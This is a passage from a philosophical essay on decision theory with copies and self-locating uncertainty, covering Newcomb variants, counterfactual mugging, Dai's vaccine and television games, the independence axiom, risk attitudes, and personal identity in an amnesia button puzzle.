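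The being has to mislead the copy, though, because according to the rules the boxes are already full or empty when you choose, and this is false for the copy. An honest being could say "either you are my copy or I have already filled the boxes", but then you would not be sure you were in Newcomb's problem. Neal accepts that someone might reject the scenario for this reason, but he thinks such a person should also give up the idea of a nearly perfect predictor.

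### A copy that cares only about itself

Now suppose that the original and the copy each care only about themselves, and that the being deletes the copy as soon as it has chosen, so the copy gets nothing either way. Taking one box then costs the chooser $1,000 if she is the original and makes no difference to her if she is the copy. Her credence in being the copy is still one half, so she expects to lose $500 by taking one box, and she takes both. The earlier expected gain of $499,500 from taking one box depended on the copy wanting the original to have the money.

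Neal doubts that such a selfish copy is coherent, because it has nearly the same thoughts as the original and is never sure that it isn't the original. He adds that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared strictly about "me" would not care about her own future either. But a person can care about her later self because she will become that self, and the copy will never become the original. His reply works only for someone who thinks a future self matters because of resemblance.

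Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a version of Lewis's two prisoners in which an AI system and a perfect copy of it far away each want money only for themselves. Taking the $1,000 is better for the chooser whichever of the two it is, so uncertainty about its identity gives a causal decision theorist no reason to leave the money. Both take the $1,000 and miss the million. Carlsmith thinks this is plainly a mistake, and that doubt about who you are cannot save causal decision theory.

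A selfish chooser's answer can depend on what happens to the copy afterwards. If the copy will be deleted whatever it chooses, the deletion doesn't affect her answer, though it gives anyone who wants to survive a reason to delay choosing. Suppose instead that the being will torture the copy if it takes both boxes, and avoiding this is worth L dollars to the chooser. Taking one box then has an expected gain of ½ × L − ½ × $1,000, so she takes one box if L is above $1,000. Like Dr. Evil, she acts out of fear for herself, and the original's million is a side effect.

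The being could also punish the copy for taking one box. A chooser who cares about both the original's money and her own suffering would still take one box, unless she would give up more than $999,000 to avoid the punishment.

A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the copy finds when it opens the box. The copy might find simulated money that it can go on to enjoy, in an amount that doesn't depend on its choice. In that case, a selfish chooser is $1,000 better off taking both boxes, whether she is the copy or the original.

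### More than one copy

A being might seem able to strengthen the case for one box by running more copies. With three copies, the chooser's credence in being one of them rises to 3/4. But if the being picks one of the three at random and goes by its choice, each copy has only one chance in three of deciding what goes into the box. For a copy that cares about the original, taking one box then gains

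¾ × ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000 = $249,750.

There are four instances, so the total is again $999,000.

Forgetting to divide by three leads to the wrong choice when the amounts are closer. Suppose the being would put only $400 in the opaque box. Taking both boxes is the better policy, because it leaves the original with $1,000 instead of $400. But without the division, taking one box appears to gain ¾ × $400 − ¼ × $1,000 = $50. Dividing each copy's influence by three turns this into a loss, since ¼ × $400 − ¼ × $1,000 = −$150. Dai's die example needed the same correction.

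The argument has a different problem if the being bases its prediction on what most of the three copies do. A chooser who expects all the others to take one box can't change the majority by herself. If she is a copy, her choice has no effect, and if she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. She therefore expects to lose $250 by taking one box, and would rather take both. But if everyone reasons this way, the opaque box will be empty.

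Neal has the instances randomize. If each takes one box with probability p, a copy's choice decides the prediction only when the other two copies disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Taking one box then has an expected gain of

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, so at that value she has no reason to prefer either act. It is also the best value of p for the original, whose expected winnings are eight cents higher than if everyone always took one box.

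However, if p is 0, the formula gives a loss of $250 for taking one box, so a chooser who expects everyone to take both boxes will take both too. She is then stuck, like the person who settled for $1 by pressing the right button twice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) found the same problem in a version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, in *Can CDT rationalise the* ex ante *optimal policy via modified anthropics?* With credences based on imagined simulations, a causal decision theorist could settle on cooperating about 88% of the time, about 36% of the time, or never. The first is best for her and the second is worst.

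### Predicting without simulating

The first person to reply to Aaronson's post objected that the being might be able to predict your choice without running a copy of you. Neal agrees that it could do so with moderate accuracy. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the being gets 80% of its predictions right by using something like church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. The being runs no copy that you could be, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist takes only one, because the expected payoff given that choice is higher whenever the being's accuracy is above 50.05%.

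Neal thinks taking both boxes is right in this town, and taking one is right only when the being simulates you. The right choice therefore depends on how the being makes its predictions as well as how often they are correct. A being that simulates people perfectly could also have a record of 80% if a careless assistant sometimes filled the boxes wrongly.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is certain to match your choice, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of you even if nobody ran a simulation. How the predictor works would then not matter. They extend this to a predictor that is right 75% of the time by imagining that it first tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it runs a copy of you and is always right.

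As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one instance of you on heads and two on tails. A thirder's credence in being the copy is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4. With the usual amounts, a causal decision theorist with either credence takes one box, expecting to gain about $332,667 over taking both as a thirder, or $249,250 as a halfer. If the transparent box held $400,000, taking one box would still be the better policy, with an expected value of $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. The thirder would expect to gain about $66,667 by taking one box, but the halfer would expect to lose $50,000 and would take both. As with Beauty's bets, causal decision theory agrees with the best policy here only when combined with the thirder's credence.

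It is hard to see what this credence is about if the being only looked at a church membership list. Dr. Evil can wonder whether he is Dup because Dup exists, but nobody in the town is the prediction. The imagined copies seem to do little more than make CDT agree with a policy we already knew was best. Cooper and colleagues also report that the method requires the prediction to vary at least continuously with the chooser's policy. When a small change in the policy can make the prediction jump, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating credence makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

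### Paying for what would have happened

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a puzzle in which you know that you can no longer get the reward. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

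Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, while refusing was worth nothing. Now that you know the coin landed tails, paying only makes you $100 poorer. Paying neither causes you to receive anything nor is evidence that you will, so followers of CDT and EDT both refuse.

A commenter compared this to a lottery with a $10,000 prize and two tickets left. While you are out, your neighbor buys one of them for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Other commenters agreed that you should pay him back. One pointed out, however, that you have a long-term relationship with your neighbor but not with Omega. Your neighbor also spent $100, whereas Omega spent nothing.

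Omega might use a copy too. If the coin lands heads, Omega could run a copy of you, tell it that the coin landed tails, and ask it for $100 to find out what you would have done. Only the copy then faces the request if the coin lands heads, and only the original faces it if the coin lands tails. If the copy cares about the original, a causal decision theorist with a credence of one half in being the copy expects to gain $4,950 by paying, which is also what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. But in this version Omega lies to the copy about the coin, and Nesov stipulates that Omega is absolutely honest. If you trust Omega, you know that you are the original and that the coin landed tails. The argument for paying then has to rest on the policy's value before the toss.

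That value depends on what else might have happened to you. Another commenter invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you were certain to meet one of the two, with probability p of meeting No-mega. The policy of paying was worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing was worth p × $10,000, so paying was better only if p was below about 33%. A defender of paying who says that No-mega no longer matters once Omega has turned up needs a reason for using what she has learned about Omega while ignoring what she has learned about the coin.

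### When the person who benefits exists

In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation. This rules out paying for the sake of another version of you who saw heads.

We can change the puzzle so that the beneficiary exists. An experimenter who predicts people perfectly copies you and tosses a coin to decide which of the two people to ask for $100. If the experimenter foresaw that the person asked would pay, the other person has already received $10,000. The policy of paying is again worth $4,950, but this is now an average over two existing people instead of two possible results of the coin toss.

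Suppose you are the person asked, and you know it. You also know that you are not a simulation run to make the prediction. The decision theories then give these answers:

| | Heads was only a possibility | The other person exists |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | refuse | refuse |
| EDT, if you care only about your own money | refuse | refuse |
| EDT, if you care equally about both people | refuse | pay |
| UDT, if you care equally about both people | pay | pay |

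The other person's existence matters to an evidential decision theorist who cares about both people, because paying costs $100 and is conclusive evidence that the other person has $10,000. If heads were only a possibility, nobody would have the $10,000, so paying couldn't be evidence that someone does. The other person's existence makes no difference to a causal decision theorist, because paying now can't affect a prediction the experimenter has already made. It also doesn't change the answer under UDT, where the chooser uses the odds from before the toss, but she can now defend her answer by pointing to someone who is better off because she is disposed to pay.

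In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov objects to treating existence as settled before you choose, because a policy can determine which instances exist. He imagines five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. A copy of you in each occupied room writes down an integer, and a room is occupied only if its number is within one of that integer. A policy of writing 3 means that rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied, while a policy of writing 7 leaves every room empty. In counterfactual mugging, however, the coin determines which outcome is real, and paying on tails doesn't bring into existence anyone who saw heads. The rooms example therefore doesn't show that a merely possible beneficiary should count as much as an actual one.

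A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* replaced the $100 payment with the deaths of fifteen people, in exchange for a much greater benefit had the coin landed heads. In Nesov's version, fifteen people would die and nobody would gain anything. If the benefit went to people who exist, someone could at least argue that it outweighed the deaths.

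## Nonlinear utility and outcomes that exist side by side

To calculate what a button is worth, Alice values what she would get as Alice separately from what she would get as Bob. This works only if what one of them gets doesn't affect how much she values what the other gets. In ordinary gambles, an assumption called the independence axiom lets her value each outcome separately.

### The independence axiom

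According to the independence axiom, for any prospects A, B and C and any probability p, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, illustrates this with a coin toss that sends you either to Freedonia or to Sylvania. If someone adds travel money to the Freedonia trip, you should prefer the new gamble to the old one, and you can conclude this without considering Sylvania.

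Expected utility theory is equivalent to the axiom plus three other conditions: you can compare any two prospects, your preferences are transitive, and no prospect is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles every choice.

The axiom is plausible because only one outcome becomes actual. If C happens, you get the same thing whichever gamble you took. If C doesn't happen, it is hard to see how the mere possibility of it could make A better or worse.

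Many people's choices still conflict with the axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, they prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the other 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

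Gustafsson argues that such preferences are irrational. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two choices you will face. Since you have a definite preference in each, you would pay a little to get the option you prefer. But if you planned to take the other option in both cases, you would have the same overall chance of each prize and keep the money.

### Dai's objection and the vaccine game

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai argued that the axiom is no longer justified when the probabilities are self-locating credences. If Alice is unsure whether she is Bob, what happens to Bob will happen whether or not she is him. The outcomes for the two people can then interact. One person's act may physically change what the other's act achieves, or the value of an outcome for one person may depend on what the other has received.

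He added a game to show how values can interact. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives the presser vaccine A, and button B gives the presser vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. Dai gave no odds, so we'll assume that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to work.

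| Button that both press | If vaccine A works | If vaccine B works | Chance that it protects someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | protects both | protects neither | 50% |
| B | protects neither | protects both | 50% |
| C | protects the original | protects the copy | 100% |

Button C is clearly the best, even though each person has a 50% chance of protection whichever button they both press, so the expected number of protected people is always one. Button C is better only because protecting a second person adds nothing to the goal once the first is safe. Utility is nonlinear here, meaning that you can't find the total value by adding up a separate value for each person.

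Suppose you value each person's result separately, with utility a for "I receive vaccine A" and b for "I receive vaccine B". Button A is then worth a, button B is worth b, and button C is worth qa + (1 − q)b, where q is your credence in being the original. This average can never be higher than both a and b, so no choice of utilities makes button C the best. Dai thought that a and b have no fixed values, because you would rather have vaccine B if the other person has A, and vice versa.

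The alternative is to describe an outcome by what both people receive. If both press button C, the original has vaccine A and the copy has vaccine B, whichever of them you are. If that outcome has utility U, the expected utility is qU + (1 − q)U = U. This makes button C the best choice, but q cancels out. The probability of being the original therefore has no useful role under either description. Dai concluded that such probabilities would have to get their meaning from their use in some wider decision theory. Without such a theory, he thought, it was not completely clear what people were disagreeing about in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

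### Does the game violate the axiom?

One commenter on Dai's post saw no problem, because being at a different location is a different state of the world, whose utility you can calculate separately. But the calculations with q already treat the two locations as separate states, and they either fail to favor button C or make q irrelevant. The commenter also argued that a complete description of the world would include which person you are, leaving nothing to be unsure about. Someone else replied that an uploaded mind could have perfect amnesia, so it could really be unsure which person it is.

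Slepnev recast the game without vaccines or copies. Two people in separate rooms each have buttons labelled "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins $100 if they choose different numbers. He asked what was supposed to be interesting about it. Dai answered that the paradox disappears in this version because game theory already allows for interactions between players. The solution doesn't use the probability of being in room 1, which was Dai's point.

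Another commenter compared how many numbers each approach needs. Each person has three choices, which makes nine pairs, and a utility function for both people together can give each pair its own value. Someone who values each person's result separately has only six values, three for each person, and the probability of being the original can serve as the weight on the original's three. But adding separate values can't represent a preference for different vaccines. The two mismatched pairs, A with B and B with A, together have the same total as the two matched pairs, so they can't both be better than both matched pairs.

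To show that the game violates the axiom, Dai first replaced C in the axiom with vaccine B. You prefer "one of us gets A and the other gets B" to "we both get B", so the axiom implies that you prefer A to B. He then replaced C with vaccine A instead. You don't prefer "we both get A" to "one of us gets B and the other gets A", so the axiom implies that you don't prefer A to B. A commenter objected that the axiom has no consequences unless you already prefer A to B. The objection is mistaken if the axiom is an "if and only if", as Dai stated it.

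Gustafsson also gives a weaker version, which requires only that if you prefer A to B, you prefer a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. Even this version rules out preferring an even gamble M between A and B to each of A and B. If you prefer M to B, you must also prefer "M or A, with equal chances" to "B or A, with equal chances", which is M. But if you prefer M to A, you must prefer M to "M or A, with equal chances", which contradicts the first preference.

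A more serious objection is that button C isn't a gamble between the results of the other two buttons. If both people press A, both get vaccine A, and if both press B, both get vaccine B. If both press C, they get different vaccines. When a commenter raised this years later, Dai agreed that preferring C doesn't violate the axiom if the chooser follows EDT and treats her press as evidence of the other person's. He thought he had assumed CDT uncritically. Under CDT, he said, pressing C just gives a 50% chance of each vaccine, so preferring it to both other buttons does violate the axiom. He now saw the vaccine game as more of an argument against CDT than against independence, though he thought his point about physical interaction might still hold.

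CDT can avoid this criticism too if the chooser values what both people end up with. With a credence of one half in being the original, the chance that someone gets an effective vaccine is:

| | The other presses A | The other presses B | The other presses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You press A | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| You press B | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| You press C | 75% | 75% | 100% |

A causal decision theorist who expects the other person to press C should press it too. More generally, she should press C if the chance that the other person presses it is greater than the difference between the chances of A and B. Her credence about who she is enters this calculation, because each 75% is an average of the 100% that applies if she is one of the two people and the 50% that applies if she is the other. But this credence weights outcomes that cover both people, and if she is certain that the other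 person will press C, she can do no better than pressing C, whatever her credence.

### A game with two presses

Another commenter on Dai's post gave a game with physical interaction. You enter a room, press one of two buttons, lose your memory of the visit, and enter again. Each time you press button X, it pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if it hasn't paid already. Since you can't tell the visits apart, you press the same button both times unless you have a random device.

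Pressing X twice is worth 2p × $100. Pressing Y twice wins the $150 unless both presses fail, so it is worth (1 − (1 − p)²) × $150, or (2p − p²) × $150. The difference in favor of Y is

$50 × p(2 − 3p),

so Y is better when p is below 2/3 and X is better when p is above 2/3.

This does not violate independence, though it may appear to. A press of Y pays with probability p(1 − p/2), because there is an even chance that you are on your second visit, and if so, a chance of p that you have already won the prize. With this figure, the two buttons are equally good at exactly p = 2/3. If a press of Y paid with probability p, Y would be better for every p, because $150 is better than $100. This calculation needs a self-locating credence of one half, but you can reach the same answer by comparing the two policies, as the first calculation did, without asking which visit this is.

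A random device removes the abrupt switch. If you press Y with probability r each time, the policy is worth 200p + 100pr − 150p²r² dollars. For p above 1/3, this is highest when r is 1/(3p). At p = 2/3, the best policy is to toss a fair coin on each visit, which is worth $150, while always pressing the same button is worth $133.33. The best result comes from pressing each button once, and only a random device gives you a chance of doing that.

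### Interaction between possible worlds

In a reply to Dai's post, Nesov argued that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. His counterfactual mugging is an example, because the argument for paying after tails depends on what Omega would have done after heads.

Dai published UDT two months after this exchange. He later wrote that the exchange had influenced it, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a later essay that urges people to abandon expected utility theory. UDT still uses expected utility but applies it to whole histories, so it can account for interactions between people in the same world, such as the two who need different vaccines. It links the two branches of a coin toss through the policy, so independence fails as a rule for comparing acts one branch at a time but still holds for comparing the probabilities of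 complete histories. Dai had described the use of expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics as a placeholder, and he said in the comment that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

### The television and the stereo

Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, reached a stronger conclusion from a similar example seven years before the vaccine game, but withdrew it within two weeks. Four copies of you, called A1, A2, B1 and B2, have to guess the millionth binary digit of pi. The experimenter shows the A copies the right digit and the B copies the wrong one, but no copy knows whether it is an A or a B. A copy that guesses correctly gets a very pleasant experience, though A2's is slightly less pleasant. A copy that guesses wrongly stops running at once.

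If all four guess the digit they see, the two A copies have two different pleasant experiences. If they all guess the opposite digit, the two B copies have identical experiences, each as good as A1's. Under the self-sampling assumption, you assign a credence of one quarter to being each copy. If E1 is the better experience and E2 the other, guessing the digit you see is worth ¼U(E1) + ¼U(E2) and guessing the opposite is worth ½U(E1), so you should always guess the opposite. Dai thought that a reasonable person might prefer variety among her copies. If so, he concluded, self-sampling could only be an approximation, useful when utilities can be added.

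Two members of the everything-list, Russell Standish and Finney, disagreed. Standish could not see how the value of the pair could differ from the sum of the two utilities, each weighted by its probability. Finney argued that outcomes that cannot interact can only add. He said a twentieth apple is worth less to him than the first because by then he is sick of apples, but he would want one in each of twenty universes. Dai replied that even if we can't observe what happens elsewhere, we can learn about it from a theory, and this may change what we value here.

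He also changed the example so that the copies win prizes for the original. A television is better than a stereo, but one of each is better than two televisions. Finney's point about apples doesn't apply to this version, because the same person will own both prizes.

Dai nevertheless retracted his claim on 27 June 2002. The self-sampling assumption had seemed to give a bad answer, Dai explained, because he had forgotten to apply game theory, which the problem needs even when the players are copies with the same preferences. He used a simpler example in which two copies, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. Together their choices determine what the original receives:

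| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | a good television and a stereo | two good televisions |
| A chooses 2 | a worse television and a stereo | a worse television and a good one |

The original ranks the single prizes in the order good television, worse television, stereo. A copy that values only the prize it wins itself, with a credence of one half in being A, would therefore choose option 2, which wins a television either way. But if it considers the pair of prizes and expects the other copy to choose 1, it should also choose 1. The original then gets the good television and the stereo, and if either copy switched to 2, the original would get a less attractive pair. Both copies choosing 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

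Both copies choosing 2 may also be an equilibrium. Suppose the good television and the stereo are worth 10 together, two good televisions 7, a worse and a good television 6, and a worse television and the stereo 4. If the other copy chooses 2, switching to 1 is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 4, or 5.5, which is less than the 6 from staying with 2. A copy would switch on its own only if it were more than two-thirds sure of being A. In this example the self-locating credence helps determine whether both choosing 2 is an equilibrium, but it doesn't affect which pair of goods the original wants. Dai expected the copies to settle on option 1, either by agreeing beforehand or by each seeing that it was better.

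Game theory can therefore be used to defend the self-sampling assumption against his objection, but only by combining the credence with utilities for pairs of prizes. His 2009 argument is consistent with this, since it was directed at people who value each location's outcome separately.

### When Alice and Bob are risk-averse

For most people, an extra dollar matters less the more money they already have. Expected utility theory represents this kind of caution with a utility curve that gets flatter as wealth rises. The independence axiom allows such a curve, because a cautious person can still weigh utilities by their probabilities. A convenient example is

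u(x) = −exp(−ax),

where x is the number of dollars gained and a is higher for more cautious people.

In one round of Dai's original puzzle, a presser who cares only about her own money and has a credence of one half in being Bob values button 1 at −exp(9a) and button 2 at −½exp(−10a) − ½exp(10a). The exp(−10a) term is negligible near the point where her preference switches, so she prefers button 1 when exp(9a) is less than ½exp(10a). This happens when exp(a) is more than 2, or a is above about 0.69 per dollar.

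Someone with this value of a is extremely cautious and would turn down a coin toss that could cost her $1, however large the prize. If a is only 0.1, she would pay about $4.34 to get out of an even bet of $10, but she still presses button 2 when her credence in being Bob is one half. Her caution does lower the credence above which she presses button 1, from 0.95 to 0.89.

With two rounds, an extremely cautious presser who treats each round as a separate gamble presses button 1 both times and loses $18 instead of breaking even. Any utility curve on which more money is better ranks $0 above −$18, so no amount of caution can justify her choice. She should apply the curve to her total instead of to each round. Button 2 is risky in either round alone, but over both rounds the gain and the loss cancel. Insurance is similar, since a fire policy by itself is a gamble that usually loses money, but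 it reduces a homeowner's risk.

Caution about the total can even protect her from the credence of 0.99. Suppose it is round two, when Alice's mind has the greater measure, and the presser knows that everyone pressed button 2 in round one. Pressing button 2 again would bring her total to $0 whoever she is, while pressing button 1 would bring it to $1 if she is Alice and −$19 if she is Bob. If she is 99% sure that she is Alice and doesn't mind risk, she presses button 1, because she expects to gain 80 cents by it. But once a is above about 0.14, she won't accept a 1% chance of losing $19 for a 99% chance of winning $1, so she presses button 2. The same reasoning applies in round one, with the names reversed, if she expects to press button 2 later.

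If she expects to press button 1 in the other round, pressing it now as well gives her −$18 for certain, while button 2 gives her a 99% chance of −$19 and a 1% chance of $1. She prefers button 1, so she can end up losing $18 even though she applies the curve to her total.

### One purse and separate purses

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one woman, and all their winnings go into a single account for her, as the television and stereo did for the original. The totals are then:

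| | One purse | Separate purses |
|---|---|---|
| One round, both press 1 | −$18 | −$9 each |
| One round, both press 2 | $0 | Alice +$10, Bob −$10 |
| Two rounds, both press 1 | −$36 | −$18 each |
| Two rounds, both press 2 | $0 | $0 each |

When the copies share one purse, there is no risk even in a single round. Both policies have a certain result, and pressing 2 yields $18 more, so the account's owner would prefer it however cautious she is. If she applied her utility curve to each copy's winnings separately, she could give up $18 to avoid variation between copies that doesn't affect her account's total. This is the same mistake as applying the curve to each round.

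With separate purses, a single round leaves Alice $10 richer and Bob $10 poorer. The gain and loss don't cancel, and applying the utility curve to each person's total doesn't change them. A selfish presser who doesn't know her name can treat the two results as a gamble. But neither Alice nor Bob faced that gamble before the amnesia, when Alice knew that pressing 2 would win her $10. An outsider who averages the two utilities also needs a moral view about inequality between people, and a measure of one person's caution about risk doesn't provide one.

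### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak represents caution in another way. In her risk-weighted theory, people can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble even when each additional dollar is worth the same to them. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *On choosing how to choose* that the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome plus R(p) times the amount by which the better outcome exceeds it. Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. A typical cautious person might have R(p) = p². A coin toss that pays 3 or nothing is then worth 0 + ¼ × 3, or 0.75, so she would rather have 1 for certain.

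Someone with this function and a credence of one half values button 2 at −10 + ¼ × 20, or −5, which is still better than the −9 from button 1. She prefers button 1 only when R(1 − q) is below 0.05, that is, when her credence in being Bob is above about 0.78. With a credence of one half, she would press button 1 only if her function were much more cautious, such as R(p) = p⁵, which would make button 2 worth −10 + 20/32, or about −9.4. If she applied that function to each round separately, she too would lose $18 over two rounds.

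Pettigrew gives an ordinary case with the same structure. Someone whose function is p² has two choices to make, and she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. In the first, she can have 1 for certain, or 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The second is the same, except that she gets the 3 if it stays dry. Considering each choice by itself, she takes the certain option both times and ends up with 2. Taking the other option both times would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

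She could avoid this by resolute choice, which means choosing a plan for the whole sequence and carrying it out even if she would later choose differently. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this and notes that independence is not the only protection against such losses. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that a resolute chooser must either act against her preferences at the moment of choice or change them, and that changing them does not defend the preferences she started with. The reply was that her preference had been about the whole sequence from the start, so she never acts against it. The two-round game supports this reply for totals, because a presser who wants the best total for herself has no separate preference about each round to overcome.

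Pettigrew's own case against Buchak's theory depends on whether someone who follows it would choose it as her method for future decisions. He doesn't base his case on the loss, since a theory that does badly in one sequence of choices might do well enough in others to make up for it. An expected utility maximizer would choose expected utility theory for her future decisions. To test Buchak's theory, Pettigrew draws future choices evenly from a range of simple problems with two possible states, one of which has a probability of 0.3. In these calculations, someone with R(p) = p² would do better by her own standard to use a less cautious function, with an exponent between 1.2 and 2. He found similar results for other exponents between 0.5 and 2, but he hasn't proved that every risk function other than the neutral one fails the test.

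His result for expected utility theory assumes that the chooser's act has no bearing on which state of the world is actual. He leaves open whether CDT and EDT would also recommend themselves. This question matters for Alice and Bob because someone who follows EDT treats her own button press as evidence about the other person's.

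## Who is "me" after the memories are gone

A selfish presser in Dai's puzzle wants money for herself but doesn't know whether that means money for Alice or money for Bob. The drug may have changed what she can want as well as what she knows. Before the experiment, Alice could want money for Alice. If she still wanted that in the virtual room and had no interest in how Bob did, she could tell from this that she was Alice. Mallah pointed this out in his reply to Dai, and expected the amnesia to change both people's preferences while it lasted.

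She can still want money for "me, whoever I am". This is an indexical preference, one that depends on words like "me", "here" or "now". *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They describe their preferences in the same words but want different things. Alice and Bob are like nationalists who have forgotten which country they live in, because each wants money for "me" without knowing which person that is.

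### Bare selves and traits

George Levy, another member of the everything-list, thought the drug left even less than this. In a message Mallah quotes, he argued that without their memories Bob and Alice are not really themselves, and that each is only a bare "I", identical to the other. If so, nothing makes either of them the presser, so she can't favor herself over the other person. Button 2 then wins $10 for one of her two futures and loses $10 for the other, while button 1 costs $9 in both, so she presses 2.

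But the amnesia is temporary, and a bare self can still wonder who she will be when it ends. If 99 machines run Bob and one runs Alice, 99 of them will remember being Bob, which seems to lead back to button 1. Levy had a separate reason to ignore the machines. He thought that if you could measure your own measure, you would get the same result whoever and wherever you were. In 2003 he described this as the cosmological principle applied to many worlds. That principle is astronomers' assumption that the universe looks much the same from everywhere. His claim about measure needs its own defense, though, because memory loss doesn't support it.

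Mallah denied that the drug makes the two people identical. If Bob is evil and likes to smoke, while Alice is good and likes to play with a yo-yo, they would keep these traits and forget only which of them has which. But Mallah did not think there was a real Bob beneath the traits. He wrote that "Bobness" is "just a loose set of traits", and that what is good for "you" means nothing until you restate it. In his view, the closest you can come is to want good things for people with certain traits, which you choose from what you remember. You can be selfish in effect by valuing traits that go mostly with thoughts very similar to your own. In a message later that year, quoted in Mazer's *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness* (2001), he wrote that "you" is "just a matter of definition".

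On Mallah's account, the presser's choice depends on which traits she can still detect. A craving for cigarettes or a habit of humming would be evidence about who she is. If she can detect only traits she shares with the other person, a preference for people like her favors both of them equally, so the drug makes a selfish person impartial while it lasts.

But someone who fears the dentist's drill isn't afraid on behalf of everyone who shares her traits. Mazer thought a theory of everything could coherently include a probability that I will have one experience next, given the one I am having now. The presser's self-interest would then concern whoever has the experiences that follow from hers, and she could state it without listing any traits.

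### Counting the Bobs

Someone who wants to treat Alice and Bob impartially still has to decide how many people she is being impartial between. With 99 machines running Bob and one running Alice, the totals depend on what she counts:

| What she counts | Everyone presses 1 | Everyone presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One round, persons | −$18 | $0 |
| One round, copies | −$900 | −$980 |
| Two rounds, copies running in each round | −$1,800 | −$1,960 |
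| Two rounds, copies that exist at the end | −$1,800 | $0 |

The larger figures include Bob's loss once for each copy of him, so nobody pays $900. In one round, button 1 costs 100 copies $9 each, for a total of −$900, while button 2 gives Alice's single copy $10 and costs 99 copies of Bob $10 each, for a total of −$980.

Mallah counted copies because he thought any reasonable goal depends on the measure of conscious thoughts, as he said in the thread where Dai proposed his oracle. One such goal is to maximize the number of thoughts that are happier than "life sucks". For this reason, he thought an impartial observer would favor button 1 in the single round, provided the experimenter would not later switch the hardware.

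If the hardware does switch, Mallah counts by the final measure, which is the measure each person has afterwards. Suppose the presser is in round one of the two-round game. If she is one of the 99 Bobs, only one Bob will be left to live with what they did, so her share of the effect is 1/99. If she is Alice, 99 copies will live with what she did alone. With a credence of 0.99 in being Bob, she values button 2 at

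0.99 × 1/99 × (−$10) + 0.01 × 99 × $10 = $9.80,

and button 1 at −$9 by the same method. Multiplying by the 100 copies gives +$980 and −$900. Her credence has canceled out, and only the final numbers of Alices and Bobs affect the answer.

This explains why Mallah's presser chooses button 2 in round one, but it doesn't justify pressing 2 in both rounds. In round two, the final measure is the same as the current one, so button 2 is worth −$980 and button 1 is worth −$900. The best policy by his rule is therefore to press 2 and then 1. This leaves Alice $1 richer and Bob $19 poorer, for a total of +$80 across 99 Alices and one Bob. Following the rule beats pressing 1 twice because the weights stay the same in both rounds, but those weights favor Alice 99 to 1 only because the experimenter ran her on the larger hardware last. If the experimenter gave Alice and Bob one machine each before they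 spent the money, then by the same rule pressing 2 twice would be worth $0, pressing 2 and then 1 would be worth −$18, and pressing 1 twice would be worth −$36.

When we should count copies depends on what the buttons do. Money benefits people when they spend it, so it makes sense to count whoever exists then. If the buttons gave electric shocks instead, we would have to count the copies who felt them in each round. If the shocks were proportional to the dollar losses, and pleasures to the gains, pressing 1 twice would be better for the copies taken together.

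### Body, memory and survival

Mallah compared the presser's position in round one to thinking that she is probably Bob and will probably die after the round, with Alice replacing her. Whether she would really die depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The bodily account, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, is based on physical continuity, while the psychological account is based on continuity of memory, character and intention.

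In a single round, the two accounts lead to the same choice, because both distinguish Alice from Bob and neither tells the presser which one she is. They can diverge when the experimenter swaps the hardware. Suppose the presser identifies with the machines that run her, which are the nearest thing she has to a body. The cluster of 99 machines runs Bob in round one and Alice in round two. Button 2 therefore costs its occupant $10 both times, while the occupant of the single machine wins $10 both times. With a credence of 0.99 in being on the cluster, the presser values pressing 2 twice at

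0.99 × (−$20) + 0.01 × $20 = −$19.60,

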